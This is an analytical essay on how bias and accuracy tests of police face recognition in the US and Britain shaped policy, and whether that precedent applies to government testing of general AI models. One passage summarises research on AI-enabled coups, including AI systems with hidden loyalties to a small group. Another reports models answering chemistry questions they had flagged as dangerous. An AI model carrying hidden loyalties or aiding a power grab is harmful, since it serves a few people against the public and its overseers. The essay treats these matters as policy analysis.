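Finally, lower error gives the operator more power. A more accurate system misses fewer of the people on a watchlist, and it also makes longer watchlists practical. False alerts depend on the length of the list multiplied by the false match rate, so a lower rate can offset a longer list:

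$$1{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}=10{,}000\times\frac{1}{100{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

If the false match rate falls tenfold, the police can watch for 10,000 people instead of 1,000 without stopping more innocent passers-by. A city that measured only its false alerts would see no change. A restriction based only on error would therefore lose its justification as the technology became more useful for tracking people.

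Making face recognition software fairer can also make it more useful for surveillance. One way to reduce a high error rate in a minority group is to train the software on more pictures of its members. They would then be less likely to be falsely arrested, but a hostile government could find them more easily.

The argument is sound, but it applies only to restrictions that rest on error alone. Washington's warrant requirement and Virginia's rule that local police need express permission from the legislature would still make sense if the software were perfect. Campaigners can object to both errors and surveillance, as the ACLU does, but errors may be easier to campaign on because it is much easier to find a wrongly arrested man who can tell his story on television than someone who stayed away from a protest for fear of the cameras.

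Testers should still measure errors, and developers should still fix them, because people lose months of their lives to false matches. Leaving the errors in place because they make surveillance unpopular would protect everyone's privacy by harming the people the software falsely matches most often, who in NIST's mugshots were American Indians, African Americans and Asians. That protection also wouldn't last long, since customers will pay for better software whether or not NIST measures it.

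Virginia's 2022 law combined a required test score with limits on use. It barred the state police from tracking an identified person through public places in real time and from using a match to establish probable cause for a warrant. Both limits applied whatever the score. But the law also lifted the ban on local police use of face recognition, and the required score gave the law's supporters an answer to people who worried about accuracy. The score did not address the concerns of those who opposed lifting the ban because of surveillance, though the tracking rule gave them some protection.

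The tracking rule then expired on the same day as the score requirement. Local and campus police again needed express permission to use face recognition. The 2021 ban had never covered the state police, so they appear to be left with neither the ban nor the limits that replaced it.

A bill in Congress would stop federal agencies from using biometric surveillance systems unless Congress explicitly authorised them, Kimery (2026) reported in September 2026 in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*. A better NIST accuracy score would not satisfy that condition, although a system's supporters could cite one when asking Congress for permission.

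## Britain's laboratory tests of police face recognition

British police have had a legal reason to check their face recognition software for bias since 2020. That year the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of live face recognition, partly because the force had never established whether the software treated people differently by race or sex. In August 2021 the Home Office agreed to fund a test for London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), and at the end of that year the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) won the contract to test the software that both forces used.

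NPL has since tested three more products for the Home Office or for police bodies. Its reports should be easier to act on than NIST's rankings, because NPL tests one product that British police use or plan to use and measures its errors at a range of thresholds. Some of its reports also judge whether the product is "equitable", meaning that any differences between groups are too small to matter to the people affected. A force that gets a bad result may be able to fix much of the problem by changing the threshold.

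### Volunteers in the crowd

NPL collected its test data in July and August 2022. It recruited 401 people, most of them through agencies for actors and film extras. The under-18s came from the police cadets. All consented to having their pictures used in further tests of police face recognition. NPL photographed them in the style of a police mugshot, with phones and with ordinary cameras, and they took selfies.

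The volunteers then joined the crowds at five real police operations, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most walked past the live cameras ten times, and staff scanned a barcode on each person's badge to log every walk. NPL asked them to walk normally, but not to look down at their phones. The police left the volunteers off the real watchlist to avoid interrupting the operation, and NPL later replayed the video against its own watchlists. The log let NPL count misses as well as false alerts.

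To make the search harder, NPL added about 180,000 custody images (mugshots) from the Met's files. They show about 116,000 people, none of whom had volunteered, with equal numbers of images of Asian, Black and white men and women. Besides the 401 volunteers, an estimated 132,000 members of the public walked through the filmed areas, and NPL discarded any alerts about them.

The replay tested the software on real street video, but it did not test the officers who decide whom to stop. Some of the conditions also made the software's task easier. Every filming day was bright and sunny, and NPL took the watchlist photographs on the same day as the video, whereas a real custody image may be years old. NPL has used this collection, or one much like it, in all its later tests for the police. That makes the products easier to compare, but all the results depend on the same few hundred faces.

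### The 2023 study and the Met's threshold

Mansfield tested NEC's software, which both forces were using. At a threshold of 0.6, it found 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist, while earlier versions had found about 72%. Its false alert rate was about 1 in 6,000 with 10,000 faces on the watchlist, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the earlier versions, which had searched shorter lists. In searches of still photographs with no threshold, the software ranked the right person first every time.

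The live system found 83% of people under 20, compared with 93% of those aged 42 and over. Mansfield thought height explained part of the gap. The under-18s had all come on the busiest day, when taller people could block the camera's view of them.

False alerts depended heavily on the threshold. No volunteers triggered a false alert against the full set of custody images at 0.64 or above, and seven did at 0.6. There were more false alerts at 0.58 and 0.56, and a significantly larger share of them involved Black volunteers. Mansfield therefore recommended a threshold of 0.6 or higher where operationally possible.

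The Met set its cameras' match threshold at 0.6 or higher and cited the study when it resumed live face recognition. The test did restrict how the police used the system, but they gave up very little. The software's default threshold was already 0.6, and at that setting it still found almost nine in ten of the people on the list.

The Met could also cite the study in reply to critics who said the cameras were biased. At 0.6, Mansfield found no statistically significant difference in false alerts between ethnic groups. But seven people are too few to reveal anything except a very large difference, so the result does not show that the groups were treated equally.

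Other critics objected to how police had tested the technology on the public. In *From 'wild west' to 'responsible' AI testing 'in-the-wild'* (2025), Karen Yeung of the University of Birmingham and Wenlong Li examined live trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. They argued that street trials can violate people's rights and need rules, both to protect the public and to produce sound evidence. NPL's method addresses part of this objection, because it measured errors on volunteers and a false match in its replay could not lead an officer to stop anybody. But NPL still collected its video at operations where police were scanning tens of thousands of people who had not agreed to take part.

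### Corsight and the pause in Essex

In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory reported on live face recognition software from Corsight. At a threshold of 55, which some police operations had used, the software found 89% of the volunteers on the watchlist. With 18,000 faces on the watchlist, the expected rate of false alerts was about 1 in 5,700.

NPL estimated that second figure by running the software with 180,000 faces, counting seven false alerts in about 4,000 walks, and dividing the rate by ten. The seven alerts came from three people. The published averages imply that one Black woman caused five of the alerts, because she triggered one on half of her ten walks. Without her, the reported rate would have been less than a third as high.

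NPL judged the software equitable at a threshold of 55 and not equitable at 50, in both cases with 18,000 faces on the watchlist. A system failed only if the difference between groups was statistically significant and the worst-affected group's false alert rate was above 1 in 1,000, a limit taken from national police guidance. At 50, the expected rate for Black women was about 1 in 375, and no white volunteer triggered a false alert. At 55, the rate for Black women was about 1 in 1,200, so the system passed narrowly.

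A force could also pass at a threshold of 50 by cutting its watchlist to 1,800 faces, which would lower the expected error rate for Black women to about 1 in 3,700. A shorter watchlist limits surveillance as well as errors, and few of the other tests have given police a reason to shorten one.

Essex Police, which uses Corsight's software, also had it tested on the street. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth reported on a University of Cambridge study in which 188 actors walked past police vans in Chelmsford. The cameras identified only about half of the people on the watchlist, compared with 89% in NPL's test. The settings and conditions may have differed, but a force that had read only NPL's report would have expected the cameras to identify many more.

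The cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people on the watchlist than people from other groups. NPL had found a similar pattern, with hit rates of 94% for Black men and 86% for white men, but the difference was not statistically significant. False matches were rare in Chelmsford. Four of the six people misidentified were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the participants.

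Essex Police paused its deployments because of the potential bias and worked with the supplier on an update. After a further academic assessment and some changes to its procedures, it said in March 2026 that it was confident it could resume. This is the clearest British example of a test result leading a force to pause deployments. It is also unusual because part of the problem was a high hit rate. Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, pointed out that an offender walking past the cameras was more likely to be caught if he was Black. This concern would not have arisen if the hit rate had been equally high for everyone.

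Essex Police used American test results before it had British ones. Its evidence on equality includes a 2022 study of Corsight's algorithm by the US Department of Homeland Security (Essex Police, 2026). The supplier provided the study while the force was choosing a product.

### Bias in the Police National Database

The most serious warning was about searches of stored pictures. All British police forces can search about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database with an algorithm from the German company Cognitec. Unlike most searches by American police, these searches use a threshold, so they may return no matches.

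The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this algorithm on the volunteers' photographs. When the right person was in the database and NPL set no threshold, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. Problems appeared in searches for people who were not in the database, and the table shows how often these searches returned a false match, according to who was in the picture.

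| Threshold | Listed people found | False matches, white people | False matches, Asian people | False matches, Black people | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

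At a match threshold of 0.8, the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. The rate for Black men was only 0.4%. People under 42 also had far more false matches than older people.

A false match harms the person in the database who becomes a possible suspect, not the unknown person in the search picture, though the two usually belong to the same demographic group. NPL estimated who would be wrongly matched if the people in the search pictures had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest, about 10% of whom are Black and 8% Asian. At a threshold of 0.7, about 25% of the wrong top candidates would be Black and 31% Asian. Those shares are probably too high for the real database, because two-thirds of the custody images in NPL's test showed Black or Asian people. NPL also noted that the mix of people police search for can matter more than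 the algorithm's bias.

In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.85 cut false matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%, and the software still found more than 97% of the people it should have found.

### September 2024 to December 2025

The Home Office already had some reason to suspect a problem. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that its tests in 2022, a year after an upgrade, had found more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across racial groups. They obtained internal documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates policy between forces. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, later gave Parliament the government's dates in a written answer, *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025). The following sequence combines the two sources.

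The government commissioned the test in winter 2023, alongside work to significantly increase the number of searches. It agreed contracts in March 2024, and NPL shared its initial findings with the Home Office between March and October.

In September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The NPCC ordered forces to raise the threshold, and recorded in internal documents that the change "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex.

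Forces complained almost at once. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and they said a once effective tactic now gave results of limited benefit. The NPCC reversed the order the month after issuing it. A year later, the Home Office put the number of searches at 25,000 a month. At that volume, the higher threshold would have cut searches with a possible match from about 14,000 to 3,500 a month.

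Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024. NPL delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published an updated version on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs were first told of the bias.

In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" face recognition and to search the database before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Forces had run more than 250,000 searches in 2024. It is not clear whether the inspectors knew about NPL's findings when they gave this advice.

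The Home Office released the report the same day it opened a consultation on a new legal framework for face recognition. It also published favourable test results for the algorithm it had bought for a new national service. The following month the home secretary announced that the number of vans for live face recognition would rise fivefold, to 50.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Cognitec test stated that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The person in the picture had to be missing from the database, an ordinary situation that an officer cannot identify in advance. The effect was largest when that person was a Black woman.

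The Home Office and the NPCC refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police were using. But according to the summary, the software returned the right person in more than 99% of searches at the operational setting. In NPL's results, the rate reached 99% only at a threshold of about 0.8 or lower. If the Home Office took its figure from those results, the police had returned to a setting at which about 10% or more of searches for unlisted Black women produced a false match.

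### Was the reversal reasonable?

The police had a reasonable argument, since some of the leads they lost would have identified rapists or burglars, and a possible match only starts an inquiry. A trained operator and then an investigating officer have to look at each match, and police policy requires other evidence before anyone acts. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches.

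The fall from 56% to 14% includes both right and wrong possible matches, so it does not measure how many useful leads the police lost. The higher threshold was supposed to remove wrong matches. In NPL's test, a higher threshold removed few correct ones, but it probably removed more in real use, because police pictures are often less sharp than NPL's. The police could have checked a sample of searches to see how many of the lost matches were correct. No such figure has been published, so nobody can say whether they gave up good leads or mainly got rid of bad ones. The police could also have kept the higher threshold for ordinary crimes and allowed a lower one for the most serious.

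The argument also relied on human checks that NPL had not tested. In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on them, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence, and some did not make enough further inquiries before acting. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the software. Inspectors also found users submitting blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. So the safeguard meant to make the bias harmless did not always work, and the police learned this two years after lowering the threshold again.

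Wilding and Booth also mention a case known by then, in which police arrested a man for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. Face recognition software had confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

### Why a correct warning did not bind

NPL's finding was accurate, early and easy to act on, and the police acted on it for about a month. They could change their minds so easily partly because of how they and the Home Office had set up the test.

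The Home Office commissioned the laboratory testing with the National Police Chiefs' Council and the police's chief scientific adviser. They all wanted to know about bias, but they also wanted more searches. They were therefore deciding both how serious the bias was and how much police work to give up to reduce it.

They also saw the results first. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard about the bias only in the last week of November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. No regulator, court or campaign group could object when the NPCC reversed its order in 2024, because none of them knew about the order.

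Finally, the NPCC could change the threshold by itself, and it did not have to publish its reasons for lowering it. The forces that wanted it lowered could point to searches that had returned no candidates. The people who would appear as false candidates were in no position to complain, because people do not normally find out when their old custody pictures turn up in a search.

NPL's published report on the Cognitec algorithm put little pressure on them either. It recommends no threshold, although Mansfield had recommended a minimum one for the NEC software in 2023, and it gives no overall verdict on whether the system is equitable. Readers have to compare the tables to see how much difference a small change in the threshold would make.

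This case seems to differ from the Met's mainly in how much the limit affected police work. The Met accepted NPL's advice, which it could follow by keeping the default setting, but police rejected the limit on the national database after it removed three-quarters of the possible matches. If that is typical, police will be least likely to accept limits based on test results when those limits would matter most, unless somebody else can insist on them.

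### The regulator and the replacement algorithm

The ICO asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" in December 2025. More than three months later the two were still discussing the matter, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In the same document, the ICO told all forces to test routinely for bias. Its audits of five forces produced 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Better training and record-keeping may well follow, but the police kept using the Cognitec algorithm throughout.

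In response, the Home Office chose to replace the algorithm. Its *Summary* (2025) of the second NPL test explains that the department selected an IDEMIA algorithm through an open competition, partly because of how it performed in the department's own tests. NPL then found settings at which the algorithm was highly accurate and showed no significant difference between groups.

This is an improvement, and the Cognitec findings may have encouraged it, although the Home Office might have replaced an ageing system anyway. The result holds only at certain settings, and the Home Office wrote that the police could consider changing the national settings "as a matter of operational policy". Forces that found the new system too cautious could therefore press for a lower threshold, as they did in 2024.

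By November 2026 the government's publicity no longer included the condition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias" and announced that forces could start using it in 2027. Wilding and Boffey had reported that it was due in 2026. With the later start, the police will have used the Cognitec algorithm for more than two years after learning about its bias.

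### The courts and the planned law

In April 2026 the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Met's policy on live face recognition. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who helps young people affected by violence, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

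The claimants argued that the Met's policy left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the Met's rules on locations, watchlists and authorisation were clear enough. They refused to admit expert reports on the technology's reach and effectiveness because these did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful. The claimants did not argue that the Met had breached its equality duty, the kind of argument that succeeded in 2020. The ruling therefore does not approve the software's accuracy or settle whether police may knowingly use a biased setting. *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* (Starkey, 2026) reported that the claimants were set to appeal.

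The government set out its plans for legislation on 4 November 2026. It intends to require rigorous, independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, sex and race. Police would have to use face recognition proportionately and base its use on intelligence that wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog would oversee them and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology.

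In the same announcement, the Home Office promoted wider use of the technology. It credited fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in six months and said recorded crime there had fallen by 10.5% from the year before. It gave no figures for similar areas without the cameras, so readers cannot tell how much of the fall was due to them. It also reported that police at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival had used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders, seven of whom they arrested for breaching their conditions. Most of the others were presumably correct matches too. NPL would count those matches as successes, so its error rates would not measure how often police stop people whom they then have no reason to arrest.

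Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition by March 2026, according to Parliament's research office, POST. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) of 17 November, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed plans for a law to govern the technology but noted that the Police Reform Bill had not yet reached Parliament. Webster also asked who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable, and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

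A duty to test for bias would not have changed the outcome in 2024, because the police had already commissioned a test and knew the result. To prevent a repeat, the law would have to require the police to publish the threshold they use and to get the watchdog's approval before lowering it.

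## Whether the precedent applies to tests of AI models

Some researchers want governments to measure AI systems of every kind. In an early proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) urged governments to track what AI can do and how it affects people. They cited NIST's 2019 demographic study of face recognition as an example. They wanted governments to follow it with continuous data on bias in face recognition systems on the market, and argued that companies would then reduce the bias to avoid bad publicity or new rules.

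NIST's published figures have not led developers as a whole to fix the faults it measured, which counts against the idea that public measurement makes companies fix faults. However, NIST tested prototypes, and figures for products already in use might have embarrassed companies more.

Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to monitor public research relevant to surveillance, such as software that recognises voices or follows pedestrians from one camera to the next. They expected this monitoring to help governments spot security problems early and perhaps gain "a strategic edge". Because their proposal relies on governments to oversee private companies, it offers less protection when the government itself might misuse the technology.

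*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. According to Forethought's summary, *AI-enabled coups*, the people most likely to try are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects. They could have AI workers loyal only to them, AI systems with hidden loyalties, or exclusive access to AI that outperforms the best human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons development. A capability test cannot show whom a system obeys, so it is mainly useful for assessing the danger of exclusive access.

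*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that developers should have to report their systems' capabilities, so that governments know when to restrain AI development. It acknowledges that benchmarks, or standardised AI tests, often miss important abilities.

### How general models differ from face recognition

An agency has to decide to buy a face recognition system, and a legislature can forbid the purchase, as Virginia's did. But a general AI model does many jobs, so a police force that pays for one to draft reports could also use it to search seized messages, and the city council would have no separate purchase to debate.

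A test of an AI model can also measure an ability that has many uses. A model that is good at finding connections across thousands of documents can help a lawyer prepare for trial, a journalist go through a leak, or a security service analyse intercepted messages. Readers can therefore infer less about likely uses from a high score than from a good result in a watchlist test.

For some of these uses, how much human work a model replaces matters more than its error rate. Suppose a security service intercepts 10 million messages a day and one analyst can read 1,000. Reading everything would take 10,000 analysts, who would be expensive and might leak or refuse. A model that made twice as many mistakes as the analysts would still let a handful of officials search all the messages. A useful test of this capability would have to measure both the amount of human work the model replaces and how often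 it is right.

Linking anonymous accounts to people is more like searching for a face. A tester could give the model an account whose owner the tester knows, along with a list of possible owners, and count misses and false matches. Suppose the model always recognises the true owner, and each wrong person has a one-in-a-million chance of looking like a match. A search of 1,000 employees for a whistleblower would then nearly always return only the right name. A search of a city of a million people would return the right name and, on average, one wrong one. A court should not convict anyone on that evidence, but a list of two names would be very useful to a secret police force.

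Developers also test general models before releasing them, so a company usually learns about a dangerous ability before anyone else and can decide whom to tell. The version it sells may refuse some requests that the underlying model could carry out, so a low score on that version may show only that the safeguards work. If a government can get a version without those safeguards, testers need to measure that one too.

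### NIST's new test and the government's AI centre

In July 2026 NIST launched a test of AI models that closely resembles its face recognition tests. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, developers volunteer their models for the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), and NIST runs them on unseen data and posts all the results with the developers' names. Two of the first three tasks are scientific, one on quantum devices and one on human genome data. The third is to spot public safety events in images.

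NIST reasonably justifies the public safety task by saying that people struggle to watch many cameras continuously and that a slow response can lead to deaths. But a model that does the task well would also let a government watch far more cameras than its staff could. The task resembles the airport surveillance challenge that NIST ran until 2017, although a general model may succeed where the older software failed.

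NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) FAQs* say that the programme benefits the public by speeding up AI innovation, and that a result is not an endorsement. In both respects, NIST is following the approach it took to face recognition testing.

NIST also houses the US government's centre for testing the most advanced AI models, but that centre has a very different publication policy. It began as the AI Safety Institute and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

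In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. Hsiao (2026) relayed the story from The Wall Street Journal in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

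The centre's independence was also in doubt. The Commerce Department had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, and the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The Associated Press found that a White House office had asked staff to report to it informally (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). NIST's face recognition testers have published unflattering scores for decades, but the AI centre, though also part of NIST, evidently did not have the same freedom.

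Much of the authority over AI testing has gone to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes for the US government. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), told officials to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials must consult NIST, but the order doesn't require them to give it a larger role.

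### Purchases and development targets

There is little evidence yet that government scores help buyers choose between AI models. AITE could help them do so, because any organisation can offer NIST a private dataset and a task and learn how well the leading models do on it. NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme to hundreds of tasks and datasets and to accept sensitive but unclassified government data. A police agency could then find out which model is best at sorting its own case files, which would be much more useful to it than a general ranking. But when NIST launched the programme, it had results for only one model, so buyers could not use it to compare models.

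*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2021) contains more evidence that developers treat benchmarks as targets. It describes how researchers created a language test called SuperGLUE because AI systems had outgrown an earlier one, GLUE. Systems soon matched human performance on SuperGLUE too. One would expect this if developers were working towards the tests, but it would also have happened if the systems had simply become better at language.

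Max Fenkell of Scale AI, a company that builds AI tests, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test rather than the skill. Scale sells an alternative, so it has an interest in this claim, but FERET's organisers withheld their test images to avoid the same problem.

Setting a target does not guarantee progress. Whittlestone and Clark describe a competition that Amazon held from 2015 to 2017 for robots that take items off shelves and put them away. They understood that Amazon ended it because the robots were not improving as fast as it had hoped. They still thought that better evaluation could speed up robotics, and they wanted governments to use tests partly to encourage research. A government that does this should choose the tasks carefully.

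The size of the target effect probably depends on whether customers want the ability. Companies are unlikely to advertise that their model is the best at helping people make poison. But law firms, marketers and security services would all pay for a model that can find patterns in millions of messages. A public ranking on that task could spur developers to improve their models, even if the testers meant it as a warning. As with face recognition, though, commercial demand might produce the same improvement without a test.

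### Official approval and warnings

A company could also cite a government test as proof that its model is safe. OpenAI and Anthropic have a motive to do so, since both plan to sell shares to the public and want to reassure investors and governments at the same time, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). So far, there is little evidence that government tests make companies' models seem more legitimate.

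If a company advertised that it had passed the government's classified tests, outsiders could not judge what the pass meant. The White House finished designing the voluntary tests in August 2026. Rozen (2026) noted in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that officials did not immediately explain what the tests would measure or how the results would be reported. More than a month later, the framework was still unpublished (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

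The non-profit Protect Democracy criticised the framework, and federal agencies faced a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could be hiding corruption (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). The allegations are hard to prove or refute while the criteria are secret.

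The best evidence of a warning effect also comes from private disclosures. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the AI centre about unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help to break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, although it is unclear whether they all did. The NSA then publicly urged organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than the companies had expected.

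VandeHei also reported that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". The June order forbids officials to read it as creating mandatory licensing, so it is unclear what happens to a company that refuses. But if the report is right, these tests have restrained AI companies more than any American face recognition test is known to have restrained the police.

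The comparison has an important limit, because intelligence officials had strong reason to act on a warning about broken encryption, which threatens the government's own secrets. One of their fears was that China would steal the companies' work. They would have much less reason to act on a warning that a new model lets the government identify its anonymous critics.

Public measurements can also prompt warnings about surveillance. Zhang and colleagues listed the spread of fast, cheap surveillance technology among their nine main findings for 2020, and mentioned progress in recognising faces and voices. They thanked NIST's Patrick Grother for his help. They treated better accuracy as a cause for concern, although most buyers and vendors had welcomed it. This interpretation required no new test, but people outside the government could reach it only because they knew about the progress.

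### What testers publish and what they withhold

AI companies have handled dangerous findings in very different ways. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used one of the company's models to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains both findings, neither of which affected any system in use.

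Publication let other people check the claims. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone with the code could confirm the HAWK attack, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result was harder to check, because even a computer-verified proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right thing.

Anthropic and OpenAI reported a more dangerous finding in a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, but told the public that NIST's newer "post-quantum" encryption standards were unaffected and that there was no immediate threat.

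These cases show several ways of dividing knowledge between the public and the government.

| Way of handling a result | Example from 2026 | What the public learns | What the government learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anthropic's HAWK and AES attacks | The weakness and how the attack works | The same |
| Scores without test items | AITE | How each model did, but not the data | The same, and NIST holds the data |
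| Private disclosure | The December cryptography findings | That weaknesses exist, and which standards are safe | What the weaknesses are |
| A threshold with a set consequence | Executive Order 14409 | That a classified threshold exists | The threshold, the result and early access to the model |
| A test of protective measures | DualChem, a chemistry benchmark | Where safeguards are weak | The same, and a tool for further tests |

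NIST's face recognition tests showed that the public loses little when testers withhold the test items. The classified hacking tests are much more secretive, because outsiders do not know the metrics or the threshold either. Some of that secrecy may be necessary, since attackers could learn from a detailed hacking test. There seems to be less reason for officials not to describe in general terms what they measure and what happens after a bad result.

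Deciding the consequences in advance should make a finding harder to ignore. If British police chiefs had committed beforehand to a maximum error rate, they would at least have had to break a rule when they went back to a lower threshold in 2024.

But the response to a test result has to suit the danger. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, so it would release the model widely but at first limit the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers. Limiting access makes sense if the danger is criminals, but less sense if the danger is a small group with exclusive access, because the limit can create such a group.

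The June order has the same problem, because a warning system that works by giving the government the technology cannot protect anyone from that government. When a model passes the NSA's threshold, its developer may let the government use it before others can. The order also directs officials to help federal, state and local agencies get access to covered models for cyber defence.

Testing safeguards avoids some of these difficulties. DualChem, which Scale AI developed with CAISSI and released in October, has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which answered about half the questions correctly. The best model scored about 67%. When models identified a question as possibly dangerous, they still usually answered it. Developers can learn from this result that a safeguard needs work, and publishing it doesn't show the public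 how to make anything.

A tester could apply the same idea to surveillance by measuring how well rewriting a message hides its author, or which habits make an anonymous account easy to trace. The tests of face recognition in video left out deliberate evasion, so protesters learned little from them about how to avoid the cameras. Publishing results on evasion would also help some criminals hide, and developers could use the results to defeat the protection, as they did with face masks in 2020. Still, people at risk could use them to protect themselves.

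### Who should know the result?

Private disclosure is reasonable when the government will use what it learns to protect people. The December case offers some support for this, because an attacker could have exploited the details, and companies and officials told everyone else to move to the newer encryption. VandeHei thought they had been smart to act early, and considered the NSA the only federal agency able to test the best models and handle a sudden encryption crisis.

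However, the agency best able to assess a weakness in encryption is also the most likely to want to exploit it. VandeHei notes that much of the world's most advanced code-breaking happens at NSA headquarters. There is no evidence that the agency exploited these findings, and its call for better encryption would eventually make them less useful to it. But until people upgrade their encryption, the agency will know more than they do about its weaknesses.

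The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) pointed out that officials said in one statement on 2 December that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA, in a notice the same day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both may be true, but the public could not check because nobody had named the affected algorithms.

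The case for secrecy is much weaker when the ability being tested is surveillance. Suppose a developer tests its new model, finds that it can link most anonymous accounts to real people, and tells only the government. Officials then know what to ask for, as a buyer does after reading a good product test, but the journalists, whistleblowers and protesters who use those accounts do not know that they have lost their anonymity. A legislature cannot require a warrant for a kind of search it does not know about, and a defendant may not think to ask how the police found them.

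The government also lacks the incentive that helped in December. It needs secure encryption as much as anyone, but it has little use for anonymous accounts outside undercover work. Its interests are therefore likely to diverge from the public's when a model gets better at reading intercepted messages or identifying their authors.

Opponents of publication can reply that a public score would serve as advertising. Vendors and the trade press promoted NIST's face recognition rankings, which supports this objection. Interior ministries could use a table that ranked AI models by how many anonymous critics they could identify to decide which one to buy. Wealthy governments could find this out for themselves, so publication would mostly help less capable governments. It would also give developers a reason to aim for a higher score.

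This worry is serious, but probably less so for general models than it was for face recognition. No contract for surveillance technology is known to have depended on a NIST ranking. A ministry can also try a general model that is already on sale without a government laboratory's help. The worry is greater for an unreleased model, because a published score could create demand for something customers cannot yet test.

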